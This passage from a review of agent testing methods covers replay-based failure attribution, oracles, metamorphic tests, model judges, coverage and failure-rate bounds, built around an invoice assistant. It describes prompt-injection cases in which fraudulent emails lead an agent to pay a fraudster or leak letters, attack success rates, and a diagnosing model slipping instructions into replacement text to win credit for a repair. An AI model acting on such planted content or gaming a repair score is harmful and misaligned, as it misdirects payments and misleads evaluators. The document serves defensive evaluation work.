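Most explanations of agent failures come from a person or model reading the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) instead used replay to search 596 failed runs of customer-service agents for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer complete the task. Only 66 runs (11.1%) contained such a change. In the others, the agent stopped while the task was still possible, so no single step had made failure unavoidable.

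Labels for such runs usually mark the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. On three of the test sets, a rule that always names the last step matched 67% to 96% of the labels. On the failures that replay could confirm, the same rule did little better than chance. A diagnostic model could therefore score well on these labels without identifying why the agent failed.

The 11.1% figure depends heavily on the task. With the same agent, replay found a decisive step in 36.4% of airline failures and 2.3% of retail failures. The figure also doesn't mean that logs give the wrong explanation in the other 88.9% of cases.

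ReplayRCA comes closer to measuring how often explanations from logs are correct, because its models read only the trace before proposing a correction. With the best model's corrections, 55.8% of the continued runs succeeded. The other 44.2% include wrong diagnoses and failures that correcting one action could not repair. Agreement between models was a poor substitute for replay. When Canale and Soulis scored each model by how often it chose the same step as the others, GPT-6 Astra ranked first, up from eighth by replay. The rank correlation between the agreement and replay scores was only 0.43.

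Statistics from many logs can mislead too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined ActBench, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and found that 84.9% of the unsafe runs involved hostile content in a service's response. The benchmark had placed the hostile content there in 84.6% of the tasks they could classify, so the high share is not evidence that agents are especially inclined to trust such responses. After adjusting for the type of task and attack, they found no clear difference between service responses and local files.

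One way to get better labels is to create failures deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run. It includes only errors that turned success into failure. The cause of each failure is therefore known, although inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make themselves.

### A proposed reporting standard

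Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who claims an agent acted because of something in its history should support the claim by actually replaying the run, or by using an estimation method validated against such replays. The replay should restore a state partway through the run, change only the part of the history that the claim names, and let the same agent continue from there.

They also ask for a replay certificate, which measures how closely restored runs match the original when nobody has edited the history. For exact replay, the certificate would give the share of restored runs that match. For a hosted model that never repeats itself exactly, it would show that outcomes occur equally often in restored and original runs, within a margin fixed in advance.

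None of the earlier replay methods examined in the proposal, including Causal Agent Replay, reports such a certificate. For the same proposal, two language-model agents classified notes on 41 papers about agent failures. One found a single paper that restored a working state and continued the same agent, and the other found three. These counts are rough because the agents read summaries instead of the papers. The larger experiment outlined in the proposal has not been run, so the full procedure has not yet been shown to be practical.

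### Why a replay can give the wrong answer

Replacement text can itself change an agent's behaviour. If the tester replaces the fraudulent email with "No messages found", the assistant may search again or ask the clerk for help, and the payment stops for a reason unrelated to the fraud. The apparent source of a text also matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which the rate at which models corrected the same wrong claim differed by 23 to 93 percentage points, depending on whether it was presented as the model's own thought or as coming from elsewhere. To check for such effects, a tester can try several harmless replacements of similar length and make a similar edit to an unrelated email as a control.

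The diagnosing model could also write instructions to the agent in the free text of a replacement action and get credit for a repair that came from those instructions. ReplayRCA therefore discards or shortens this text.

An edited history can also conflict with the restored world. If the tester removes the fraudulent email from the prompt but leaves it in the inbox, the assistant can read it again. If the assistant has already made a payment because of that email, the bank record will show the payment, but the new history will contain no reason for it.

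Changing one input at a time can miss causes that are each sufficient alone. Suppose two emails give the same fraudulent account, and either is enough to make the assistant use it. Removing just one changes nothing, so testing each email separately would suggest that neither matters. The tester has to remove both to see the effect. A successful repair doesn't identify a unique cause either. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the document or correcting the refund could fix the run. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest edit that turns a failure into a success. That edit is useful for repairing an agent, but it may be only one of several that would work.

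Actions that affect outside systems are another obstacle, because restoring a database doesn't recall an email or return money from another bank. Replays that continue past such an action need simulated services, and an inaccurate simulation can make the result wrong. For example, a mock bank that accepts every payment would accept one that the real bank would reject because the account holder's name doesn't match.

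Finally, the computation needed rises quickly with the length of the run. Testing every step of a 30-step run with 20 restarts each takes 600 partial runs, not counting controls. Calculating exact Shapley values could require estimates for more than a billion combinations of steps, so Shah's program samples random orderings of the steps instead. For the invoice assistant, it would take less computation to use text matching or a provenance graph to find the few emails that might have supplied the account number, and test only those by replaying the run.

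## Deciding whether an action was a failure

A replay can show that an email caused a payment, but not that the payment was wrong, because a genuine invoice causes a payment too. An oracle is the program or person that decides whether the action was a failure. Oracles for agents range from a program that checks for one particular effect to a person who reads the whole trace.

### Six kinds of oracle

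The table runs from the oracle that leaves least to judgement to the one that leaves most, with examples from the invoice assistant:

| Oracle | Example of a failure | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed effect at a sink | Money arrives in a test account that stands for the fraudster's | The user had asked for that effect | Harm through a sink that nobody is watching |
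| Check of the final state | The ledger doesn't show £240 paid to the printing firm | An acceptable result that the tester hadn't listed | The assistant read salary letters on the way |
| Rule over the trace | `pay_invoice` received an account that `get_supplier` had not returned | The clerk supplied the account of a new supplier | A harmful call that satisfies the rule, such as an inflated amount |
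| Metamorphic relation | Two wordings of one request led to different payees | The second wording meant something else | Both runs paid the same wrong payee |
| Model as judge | A model marks the payment as unauthorised | A valid but unusual sequence of calls | A plausible sequence with a step missing |
| Human reviewer | An accountant marks the payment as unauthorised | The reviewer doesn't know that a manager approved it | One bad call in a long trace |

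Checks for a specified effect, state or rule violation give the same verdict every time for the same run. They still depend on the tester's judgement, because the tester decides beforehand what counts as a failure. AgentDojo's hand-written checks are of this kind, and they missed attacks that achieved half of what the attacker wanted. A model or a person reviewing the trace can recognise harm that nobody listed in advance, but two reviewers may disagree about the same trace.

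### Blocked, reversed and completed actions

Some disagreements between oracles arise because a single verdict has to answer several questions at once. In each of these runs, the clerk asked for a payment to the printing firm, and the firm got its money:

| What else happened | Did the model choose a harmful action? | Did it have an effect? | Did the clerk get what they asked for? |
|---|---|---|---|
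| The assistant first tried to pay a fraudster, and a guard blocked the call | Yes | No | Yes |
| The assistant first paid the fraudster, then cancelled that payment | Yes, and then corrected it | For a time | Yes |
| The assistant also forwarded a salary letter to an outsider | Yes | Yes, permanently | Yes |

A check that only looks for the firm's payment would pass all three.

In the first run, the model attempted a harmful action and the guard blocked it. If the tester records the run as safe, the developer may relax the guard or give the same model a tool that the guard doesn't cover. If the tester records it as an ordinary failure, the results won't show any benefit from adding the guard. The trace contains the attempt, so a rule that checks the trace can count attempts separately from actual harm.

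The second run may leave the same balances as a run with no mistake. How much the reversal helps depends on what could happen before it. Cancelling a payment before the bank sends it may prevent any harm, but deleting a public file doesn't help if someone has already copied it. The tester needs to record that the effect occurred, how long it lasted and whether anyone could have acted on it. Who reversed it also matters, because an assistant that notices its own mistake is better than one whose mistakes a clerk has to find, though neither should have made the payment.

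Task completion and harm need separate totals. In the third run, a high score for completing tasks would hide the leak. Averaging them would give an assistant that pays every invoice and leaks a letter each time the same score as one that does nothing and leaks nothing.

### Metamorphic relations for actions

A metamorphic relation compares two or more runs, so the tester doesn't have to know the right answer for any of them. The rule that two complementary counts must add up to the total was one example. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the system. A correct system must satisfy it, so a violation indicates a fault even if the tester can't tell which output is wrong.

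One can write a relation as

*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are inputs and *f*(*x*) is the system's output. If the inputs are related in the way *R*ᵢ describes, the outputs must be related in the way *R*ₒ describes. For an agent, *x* can stand for the request together with the tools and permissions available, and *f*(*x*) for the actions that follow. Two relations suit the invoice assistant:

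- If *x*₂ rewords the request in *x*₁, both runs must pay the same payee.
- If *x*₂ is the same as *x*₁ with one permission removed, every consequential action in the second run must also occur in the first.

To test the second relation, the tester could remove access to `get_supplier`. A careful assistant would then stop or ask the clerk for the account. An assistant that instead paid an account given in an email would violate the relation by adding a payment. The relation covers only consequential actions so that asking the clerk, which is a new but welcome action, doesn't count as a violation. However, if the email happens to give the firm's real account, both runs make the same payment, and the tester won't see that the assistant took the number from an untrusted source.

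*ReliabilityBench* (2026) calls its rules action metamorphic relations and compares the final state of the system, not the wording of the reply or the steps taken. Under these rules, an assistant may look up the supplier once in one run and twice in the other, as long as both runs pay the same firm the same amount. Checking the permission relation also requires the trace, because an extra action might not change the final state.

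As in counterfactual replay, the tester also needs some runs of the original request. If the payee varies across those runs too, the assistant has a fault, but the new wording didn't cause it.

### What 560,000 metamorphic tests found

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 earlier papers and implemented 36 of them. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, which are all now old models. The models answered questions about a passage, classified sentiment, identified relations between named things, and decided whether one sentence follows from another. In one test, GPT-4 answered that a statement might or might not follow from a description of a man, but after a paraphrase it answered that the statement did follow.

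On average, 18% of the tests violated their relation, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%. The researchers reviewed 937 violations by hand and found that about 60% were real errors. Terragni (2026) explains in *From Untestable to Testable* that false alarms arise because a paraphrase or a misspelling can change the meaning of the input, and because two differently worded answers can both be acceptable.

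The misses are more serious. Cho and colleagues also had the correct answers to the original questions, so they could check what the relations overlooked:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation violated | 11% | 10% |

The model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of cases, and little more than a quarter of those violated the relation. In the rest, the model's answers still satisfied the relation, so it may have been consistently wrong. An invoice assistant deceived by a fraudulent email could fail in the same way, paying the fraudster however the clerk words the request.

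The percentages don't apply to agents. None of the four tasks involved tools, and the researchers kept the instructions fixed while changing only the text the model had to analyse. A clerk's request is itself an instruction, so rewording it is a different test. Comparing actions should also be easier than comparing text. Cho and colleagues had to use a similarity score to decide whether two free-form answers meant the same thing, but account numbers can be checked for an exact match. Rewordings that change the meaning, the other source of false alarms, would still be a problem. Terragni lists relations for agent systems among the open problems.

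### How well models judge tool calls

When no fixed rule fits, testers often ask a language model to judge the run. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such judges are on tool calls. They generated 3,808 tasks from business settings, each with 8 to 19 available tools and a known correct sequence of two to five calls. They wrote an easy, a medium and a hard version of each request, making the hard ones more ambiguous. Five models planned the calls and six judged the plans. The judges made 321,648 evaluations, each both with and without seeing the correct sequence.

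The judges gave each plan separate marks of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the choice of tools, the arguments, the order of the calls and how much of the request the plan covered. A fixed program marked the same plans against the correct sequence. A judge's agreement with the program on each mark is 1 − |*p* − *ℓ*|, where *p* is the program's mark and *ℓ* is the judge's. If the program gives 0.67 for the order and the judge gives 1, the agreement is 0.67.

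Agreement fell as the requests got harder, and it fell about 1.5 times as fast when the judge couldn't see the correct sequence. Verma and colleagues describe a ceiling of 77% to 82% for all six judges on hard requests when they weren't shown the correct sequence, although individual results ranged from 69% to 85%.

Those figures look better than they are. A judge that gave full marks to everything would have *ℓ* = 1 throughout, so its agreement would equal the plans' own average mark. The averages in the paper make the comparison possible, at least roughly, for hard requests:

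| Model that wrote the plans | Agreement from always giving full marks | Agreement of the six judges without the correct sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% |

On the best plans, the judges added essentially nothing, partly because their instructions made full marks the default. Changing the default to half marks raised average agreement by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two smallest planning models, but by no more than one point for the other three. Combining all six judges was no better than using the best one, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

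Showing a judge the correct sequence of calls raised agreement for some models but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one case, a user wanted a bacterial growth rate, a safe storage temperature and a shelf life for some cheese, and the plan left out the call for the shelf life. Gemini gave full marks for the order of the calls when it was shown the correct sequence. Without the sequence, it took off half a mark, but for a repeated call rather than the missing one. On medium and hard requests, Gemini's agreement was the same when it was shown the sequence for an unrelated task, so it probably wasn't comparing the plan with the sequence very closely.

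Asking one judge to reason before answering changed its agreement by at most 0.3 points. Separate instructions for each of the four marks raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points for one pairing of judge and planner, but for another pairing they lowered it slightly on hard requests.

The benchmark's marks are imperfect too. Human annotators accepted 92.7% of the program's marks on 120 hard plans, but they saw the marks before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree. Only one person reviewed each plan. When the researchers corrected the rejected marks, all six judges' agreement with the marks fell, by 6.9 points on average, and the top-ranked judge dropped to third.

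For the invoice assistant, the biggest gap is that the program checks argument names but not their values. A plan to pay the fraudster's account would get full marks as long as it filled in the account field, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a model judge would notice a wrong payee. It also doesn't cover the effects of the plans, because nobody executed them.

### An oracle that investigates

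In *LogicHunter*, Long, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied a judge that can gather evidence before deciding. LogicHunter looks for bugs in frameworks for building agents (LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI). It generates small test programs, many of which fail because they misuse the framework. To compare oracles, the researchers had two developers independently label 1,000 failed tests. The developers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they settled their disagreements by discussion. Only 28 of the failures were real bugs.

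| Oracle | Precision | Recall | Reports to review per real bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every failure as a bug | 2.80% | 100% | 35.71 |
| Simple judge, GPT-5-mini | 12.40% | 94.64% | 8.06 |
| Simple judge, GPT-5.2 | 29.27% | 59.29% | 3.42 |
| Active oracle, GPT-5-mini | 91.17% | 72.14% | 1.10 |

The simple judge saw only the test code and the error message. Its precision was low mostly because bugs were rare. It wrongly flagged 19.29% of the 972 harmless failures, which produced about 188 false alarms for 26 or 27 real bugs. Anyone who uses a model to look for rare harmful actions in a large set of traces will have the same problem. Giving the judge the relevant documentation barely changed its precision.

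The active oracle can search the framework's source code and documentation and run its own code. It forms a first hypothesis, then must investigate for several rounds before giving a verdict. It must also place the failure in one of six categories, only three of which count as bugs. LogicHunter reports a failure as a bug only if four independent sessions all classify it as one.

One of its finds was in a LlamaIndex component that stores facts. A test added the same fact twice, and the component kept both copies without an error. The documentation didn't make clear whether this was intended. The oracle read the source code and found a duplicate check that could never find a match, because the component stored facts as one Python data type and compared them with values of another. The code was evidently supposed to remove duplicates, so keeping both copies was a bug.

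Long and colleagues then removed parts of the oracle. Without the tools for gathering evidence, precision stayed at 90.91% but recall fell from 71.43% to 35.71%, so the evidence mainly helped the oracle confirm real bugs. Without the requirement for four matching verdicts, precision fell to 66.67% and recall rose to 85.71%, so the requirement reduces false alarms but misses more real bugs. That suits a developer with thousands of failures to sort, but a tester looking for a rare, serious harm might accept more false alarms. On a separate set of 31 known bugs, the active oracle found 60.65%, fewer than the simpler judges.

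The 91.17% figure applies to conventional code, whose source and documentation often show what it should do. For a decision fault, that evidence would have to come from elsewhere. An active oracle for the invoice assistant might look up the supplier's current account, the original order and the clerk's approval. The design seems well suited to such lookups, but LogicHunter didn't test it on agents' decisions.

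### Faults in the oracle itself

Fixed checks are programs and can have bugs. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found one while using τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and change records in a database. τ-bench's scoring function works out the correct final state by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution in it. The function returns the right verdict but leaves the database in that state. This doesn't affect τ-bench's own program, which reads the verdict only once. Chen's harness, however, scored each run again after it had ended, and so compared the reference solution's result with itself. As a result, an agent that only said goodbye would pass the database check.

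Chen corrected the results by replaying the recorded tool calls on a clean database. Of 4,320 runs, 4,194 had passed the database check, but only 2,883 passed after the correction. The overall success rate, which also depends on what the agent told the customer, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 33.6 points, while Qwen3.7-Plus lost 24.5. The correction moved DeepSeek from first of four agents to third, although its original lead was too small to be meaningful.

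Chen wrote eight checks to find such faults systematically. Five test whether scoring interferes with the environment. For example, scoring must not change the state, scoring a run twice must give the same result, and the order in which runs are scored must not affect the results. The other three check scoring against known answers: an agent that does nothing must fail, the reference solution must pass, and an accepted alternative spelling must count as correct.

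Chen then planted 21 defects from seven classes in working oracles. The classes included passing every run, ignoring the database, failing to restore the state and giving verdicts that depended on earlier runs. Chen tried each defect on τ-bench's retail tasks, its airline tasks and a small artificial benchmark. The defect measurably changed the oracle's behaviour in 57 of the 63 combinations, and the checks caught 54 of those. The checks raised no false alarms on the repaired oracle.

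The three misses, one on each benchmark, were all the same defect, an oracle that doesn't report its internal errors. One of the eight checks tests what happens when scoring stops with an error, but this oracle never reported an error, so the check recorded "not applicable" instead of a failure. A tester should therefore look into any check that didn't run before treating the oracle as sound.

The result of 54 out of 57 doesn't predict how many unknown faults the checks would find, because Chen designed both the defects and the checks, and two of the three benchmarks share the same scoring code. An attempt to apply the method to a second, independently written benchmark failed because Chen's program couldn't reconstruct the correct final state from outside.

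The simplest checks of an oracle are easy to adapt to the invoice assistant. The tester can score two scripted runs twice each, one in which the script only says goodbye and one in which it makes the correct payment. If the first run ever passes or the second ever fails, the oracle needs repair before its results can be used to judge the assistant.

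## Measuring how much has been tested and how many runs are needed

A reliable oracle can check only the runs that took place. If the invoice assistant passes 500 tests, its owner still doesn't know which of its possible actions those tests reached, or how often an action that looked safe would go wrong on another run. Coverage measures help show which actions were tested, and repeated runs help estimate how often they go wrong.

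### Code coverage and neuron coverage

A few harmless runs can cover nearly all of a harness's branches, so high code coverage shows almost nothing about which actions the model chooses.

Researchers met this problem earlier with neural networks that classify images. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage. A network consists of units called neurons, each of which outputs a number, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. In *DeepXplore*'s experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so the measure seemed to show where tests were missing.

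Later work was less encouraging. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and reports that unusual behaviour can still turn up after coverage reaches 100%. The result depends on the network and the threshold, so it doesn't contradict the lower figures in *DeepXplore*. Researchers also tried finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes one that divides the range of outputs each neuron produced in training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. But the title of another paper states its finding: *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Neuron coverage might also fail to distinguish an honest payment from a fraudulent one, because both could easily activate the same neurons.

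### How thoroughly developers test the harness

Code coverage is still useful for the harness, the ordinary code around the model. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured the coverage of the developers' own tests for ten popular open-source agents. On average, the tests executed 44.27% of the lines and 41.18% of the branches in the harness code that depends on model output, such as the code that parses a tool call.

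Coverage varied widely around this average. The tests executed 5.39% of these lines in RD-Agent, a research agent, and 92.83% in Kimi Code, a coding agent. Kimi Code's developers had written reusable helpers that imitate model responses and tools, which makes it much easier to set up a test deep in the harness.

Xiong and colleagues also examined a random sample of 700 branch conditions. They counted a condition as fully covered if the tests exercised every outcome, for example both accepting and rejecting a tool call.

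| Type of condition | Fully covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Policy guards | 15 of 30 | 50.00% |
| Handling tool calls | 63 of 165 | 38.18% |
| Recovering from errors | 9 of 51 | 17.65% |
| Coordinating the agent's work | 14 of 98 | 14.29% |
| Whole sample | 179 of 700 | 25.57% |

(The guards come from a separate classification, so they can also appear in the other rows.)

The guards scored highest, at 50%, but that figure may overstate how well the developers tested them. Xiong and colleagues suggest that guards are easy to cover because a test can replace the real policy with a stand-in that returns "allow" or "refuse". Such a test shows that the harness follows the policy's decision, but not that the real policy would decide correctly.

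Mutation testing checks whether tests detect faults as well as reach them. The tester plants small faults in the code, one at a time, and counts how many make a test fail. In the code that depends on model output, the developers' tests caught an average of 33.60% of the planted faults. Some faults went undetected because no test executed them, and others because a test executed them but didn't check the part of the result that changed.

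### Tools, permissions and instructions

For the model's choices, a tester needs something other than code to count. Huo and colleagues report that no widely accepted standard exists for deciding when an agent's tests are sufficient. The main proposals count these things:

| What the tester counts | When a run covers it |
|---|---|
| Tools | The agent calls the tool |
| Tool sequences | The agent calls those tools in that order |
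| Permitted edges | An agent calls a tool it is allowed to use |
| Forbidden edges | The trace records an attempt to use a forbidden tool, or a refusal or block |
| Delegation edges | One agent hands work to another |
| Skill constraints | The situation that an instruction applies to arises |

Tool coverage is the simplest of these. If an agent has ten tools and the tests use three, its tool coverage is 30%. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, combines tool coverage with measures for tool sequences, internal states, extreme argument values and the models the agent is meant to support. It multiplies the five and takes the fifth root, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. But a tool counts as covered after one trivial call, just as it does after a hundred varied ones, so a single payment to the printing firm covers `pay_invoice` completely.

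Edges also record which agent made the call. Suppose the company adds a second agent to answer suppliers' questions. It may call `get_supplier` (a permitted edge) but not `pay_invoice` (a forbidden edge), and it must hand payment requests to the invoice assistant (a delegation edge). A hundred questions about opening hours would produce no forbidden payment, but they wouldn't test the restriction either. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) therefore counts a forbidden edge as covered only if there is explicit evidence that the restriction was tested. A run in which a supplier demands immediate payment might provide that evidence.

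Kahani and Bagherzadeh extracted such graphs from ten multi-agent systems and had a language model write a scenario for each edge. They used the trace, rather than the language model, to decide whether a scenario had worked. The scenarios covered 54 of 75 permitted edges and 36 of 48 delegation edges, and provoked 23 violations on the 248 forbidden edges. The violations are more informative than the other two results, because a covered permitted edge shows only that the agent can do part of its job. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that full coverage would not show that a system is safe.

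In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) count the instructions in an agent's skills. They rewrite each instruction as "When X, the agent shall Y". A run covers the instruction if X happens, and it passes only if the agent then does Y. For example, one skill tells the agent to use Excel formulas when it adds calculated values to a spreadsheet. If a task involves no calculated values, this instruction remains untested even if the agent completes the task.

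Tan and colleagues applied this to SkillsBench, a benchmark of tasks that use skills. On average, the runs of five combinations of agent and model covered only 38.66% to 45.51% of the instructions. A language model judged the coverage, and it agreed with human reviewers in 88.58% of a sample. The invoice assistant could have the same gap. If its skill includes an instruction to ask the clerk whenever a supplier's bank details change, that instruction would remain untested however many payments the assistant made to suppliers with unchanged details.

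### Why arguments make every run look new

Tool sequences, which VeriGrey uses to guide its fuzzing, miss a fraud that changes only the account number. Adding the arguments of each call seems a natural remedy, but consider four runs of the invoice assistant, all of which call `read_email`, `get_supplier` and `pay_invoice` in that order:

| Run | Search term for the email | Source of the account | Amount |
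|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "printing firm" | Register | £240.00 |
| 2 | "printer invoice" | Register | £240.00 |
| 3 | "printing firm" | Register | £310.50 |
| 4 | "printing firm" | An email | £240.00 |

These count as one sequence if we compare only the tool names, and as four if we include every argument. Including every argument also makes the fraud look no more unusual than a reworded search. If the company has 20 suppliers and an invoice can be for any amount up to £1,000, to the penny, there are two million versions of an ordinary payment, even with the same search term. A test suite with 500 different payments would cover 0.025% of them.

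The tester can instead sort the arguments into a few classes. The account may come from the register, an email or somewhere else, and the amount may or may not match the invoice. That gives six kinds of payment, and a test suite can reach all of them. Run 4 now falls in a different class from the other three runs, which share one. But the tester has to choose the classes in advance, and these six wouldn't distinguish a correct payment from a second payment of the same invoice.

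### Searching for what benchmarks miss

An agent may also pass a safety benchmark because the benchmark never tests the situations in which it fails. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, built a system called SafeAudit to look for such situations. It works in four steps:

1. A language model lists plausible chains of tool calls and ways each could go wrong. For example, the agent might choose silently between two search results, use an outdated value or fail to check that an action worked.
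2. The model turns each idea into concrete requests from different users, such as a charity treasurer paying out grants. The users aren't malicious, but some are vague or tell the agent not to ask questions.
3. A language model extracts safety rules from the benchmark's own test cases. Each rule is specific enough to prevent the failure in its test case, and the researchers keep a small set that together prevents all of them.
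4. SafeAudit adds the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and re-runs the new requests. It drops a request as soon as a judge model marks the agent's behaviour as safe.

Any request that still leads to unsafe behaviour at the end counts as uncovered, because the rules learned from the benchmark didn't prevent it. In one example, the user asked the agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link from the same email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from a different, possibly malicious email.

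Chen and colleagues tested three benchmarks in four environments each, with 500 generated requests per environment. With GPT-4o-mini, between 12.8% and 78.0% of the requests remained uncovered. SafeAudit's rate of uncovered requests was higher than those of two simpler generators in 31 of 36 comparisons across three models. Stronger models did better, with rates between 6.6% and 13.4% for GPT-5 in five environments.

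These percentages are shares of all the requests SafeAudit generated, including those the agent handled safely from the start. They don't measure the share of unsafe patterns that benchmarks miss, which the paper puts at more than 20%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how many unsafe patterns exist.

They also found that the uncovered rate rose with the number of requests and then levelled off. The rate is a proportion, which settles as the sample grows even if every new failure is different from the last, so the levelling off doesn't show that SafeAudit had nearly run out of new patterns.

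Dropping a request after one safe run creates a bias in the other direction. Suppose the agent mishandles a request 90% of the time and none of ten rules has any effect on it. The chance that the agent mishandles it in all ten re-runs is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so SafeAudit would usually drop the request and wrongly count it as covered by the benchmark. Running each request several times per rule would reduce this error.

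### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites a study of conventional software by Inozemtseva and Holmes, which found no strong correlation between coverage and a test suite's effectiveness at finding faults after controlling for the number of tests. Larger suites tend to cover more code and find more faults, so coverage can look more important than it is.

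A test can also execute a faulty line without detecting the fault. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), tests written by language models triggered between 25% and 78% of the faults in model-written programs but detected at most 10%. The tests missed the other triggered faults because they didn't check for the right result.

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) has a more positive result from measuring how thoroughly tests cover the prompt that specified a program, instead of the program's code. Test suites with higher prompt coverage found more faults, even when the suites were the same size. On two sets of programming problems, tests guided by prompt coverage detected 48.9% and 57.4% of the faults, while tests guided by code coverage detected 18.2% and 23.5%. Measuring coverage of what a system is supposed to do may therefore work better than measuring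 coverage of how it does it, which is also the idea behind skill constraints. But the study tested programs, not an agent's actions.

For agents, the best evidence concerns the harness. Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for harness code that the existing tests don't reach. Its tests raised coverage more than those of four general-purpose test generators and found 43 of 250 past bugs, while the best of those generators found two. It also found 88 previously unreported bugs in the agents' latest versions, and developers have confirmed 69 of them. In one, an agent that operates a browser was supposed to remove passwords and similar secrets from its saved history, but it missed any secret in a list inside another list.

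Even in this case, coverage may not explain the whole result. HarnessTester also gives the language model information about what each part of the harness requires from the others. It found 43 of the 250 bugs with that information and only 15 without it. It missed the other 207 even though the researchers had told it which function or class contained each bug.

There is no comparable evidence for coverage of tools or edges. Bhardwaj states that higher coverage finds more faults and cites an experiment as confirmation, but the experiment's published results report tokens, cost and response times. A tester can still use low coverage to find gaps in the testing. For example, if no test has led the assistant to call `pay_invoice`, the results contain no evidence about payments.

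### What a clean record can show

Suppose a tester draws 100 emails at random from a large collection of fraudulent ones, and the assistant pays none of the fraudsters. If *p* is the probability that it pays one on a random draw, the probability of 100 clean runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. For *p* = 5%, this is only about 0.6%, so a failure rate that high would be hard to reconcile with the result. The usual upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have a probability of exactly 5%. For *n* independent runs without a failure, it is

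1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

When *n* runs produce no failures, the bound is about 3/*n*. Halving it takes about twice as many runs, so ruling out rare failures soon requires a large number of them. One failure in 100 runs raises the bound from 2.95% to 4.66%.

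The formula assumes that runs are independent, but Bhardwaj lists several ways an agent's runs may not be. A model provider may store its response to a prompt and return the same one next time, or update the model during the test. In the worst case, 100 runs all get the same stored response and provide no more information than one run would.

Repeating the same few inputs causes a similar problem. Suppose the tester runs each of 20 emails 50 times and sees no failures. If each email either always or never deceives the assistant, the 49 extra runs of each add no information, so the tester has only 20 independent observations. The bound on the share of emails that deceive the assistant is then 13.9%, not the 0.30% that 1,000 independent runs would give. Testing more emails would help more than repeating the same ones, though repeats are useful when the assistant's response to a single email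 varies.

The bound also takes every verdict as correct, so an oracle that misses failures makes it too low.

### Success per attempt and success at least once

A low failure rate may offer little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

The 1% and 63% figures describe the same agent, but a report that gave only the first would make it sound much safer than a report that gave only the second. Readers can compare results from different tests only if they know how many attempts the attacker had in each. For example, attackers in Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If every attempt had been independent and equally likely to work, the success rate per attempt would be about 0.13%.

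Real attempts are rarely so uniform. Two agents could both have an average success rate of 1% over a set of 100 fraudulent emails for quite different reasons:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| How the emails differ | Each works 1% of the time | One always works, the other 99 never do |
| Attacker sends one random email once | 1% | 1% |
| Attacker sends one random email 100 times | 63% | 1% |
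| Attacker sends all 100 emails once each | 63% | 100% |

Agent B resists an attacker who repeats the same email, but an attacker who tries the whole set is certain to succeed. Agent B's developer can study why the one successful email works, while agent A's developer has no single email to study. Both agents have the same average, so a tester should also record the results for each email separately.

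### Testing whether a new version is worse

Developers use regression testing to check whether a change to an agent's prompt or model has made it worse. A conventional regression test passes or fails, but Bhardwaj's AgentAssay adds a third verdict, "inconclusive".

Suppose the invoice assistant must handle at least 85% of invoices correctly, and it gets 90% of the test invoices right. AgentAssay calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate. It passes the assistant if the whole interval is at or above 85%, fails it if the whole interval is below 85%, and otherwise calls the result inconclusive. The interval starts at about 79% with 50 runs and about 83% with 100 runs, so both results are inconclusive. With 200 runs, it starts just above 85%, and the assistant passes.

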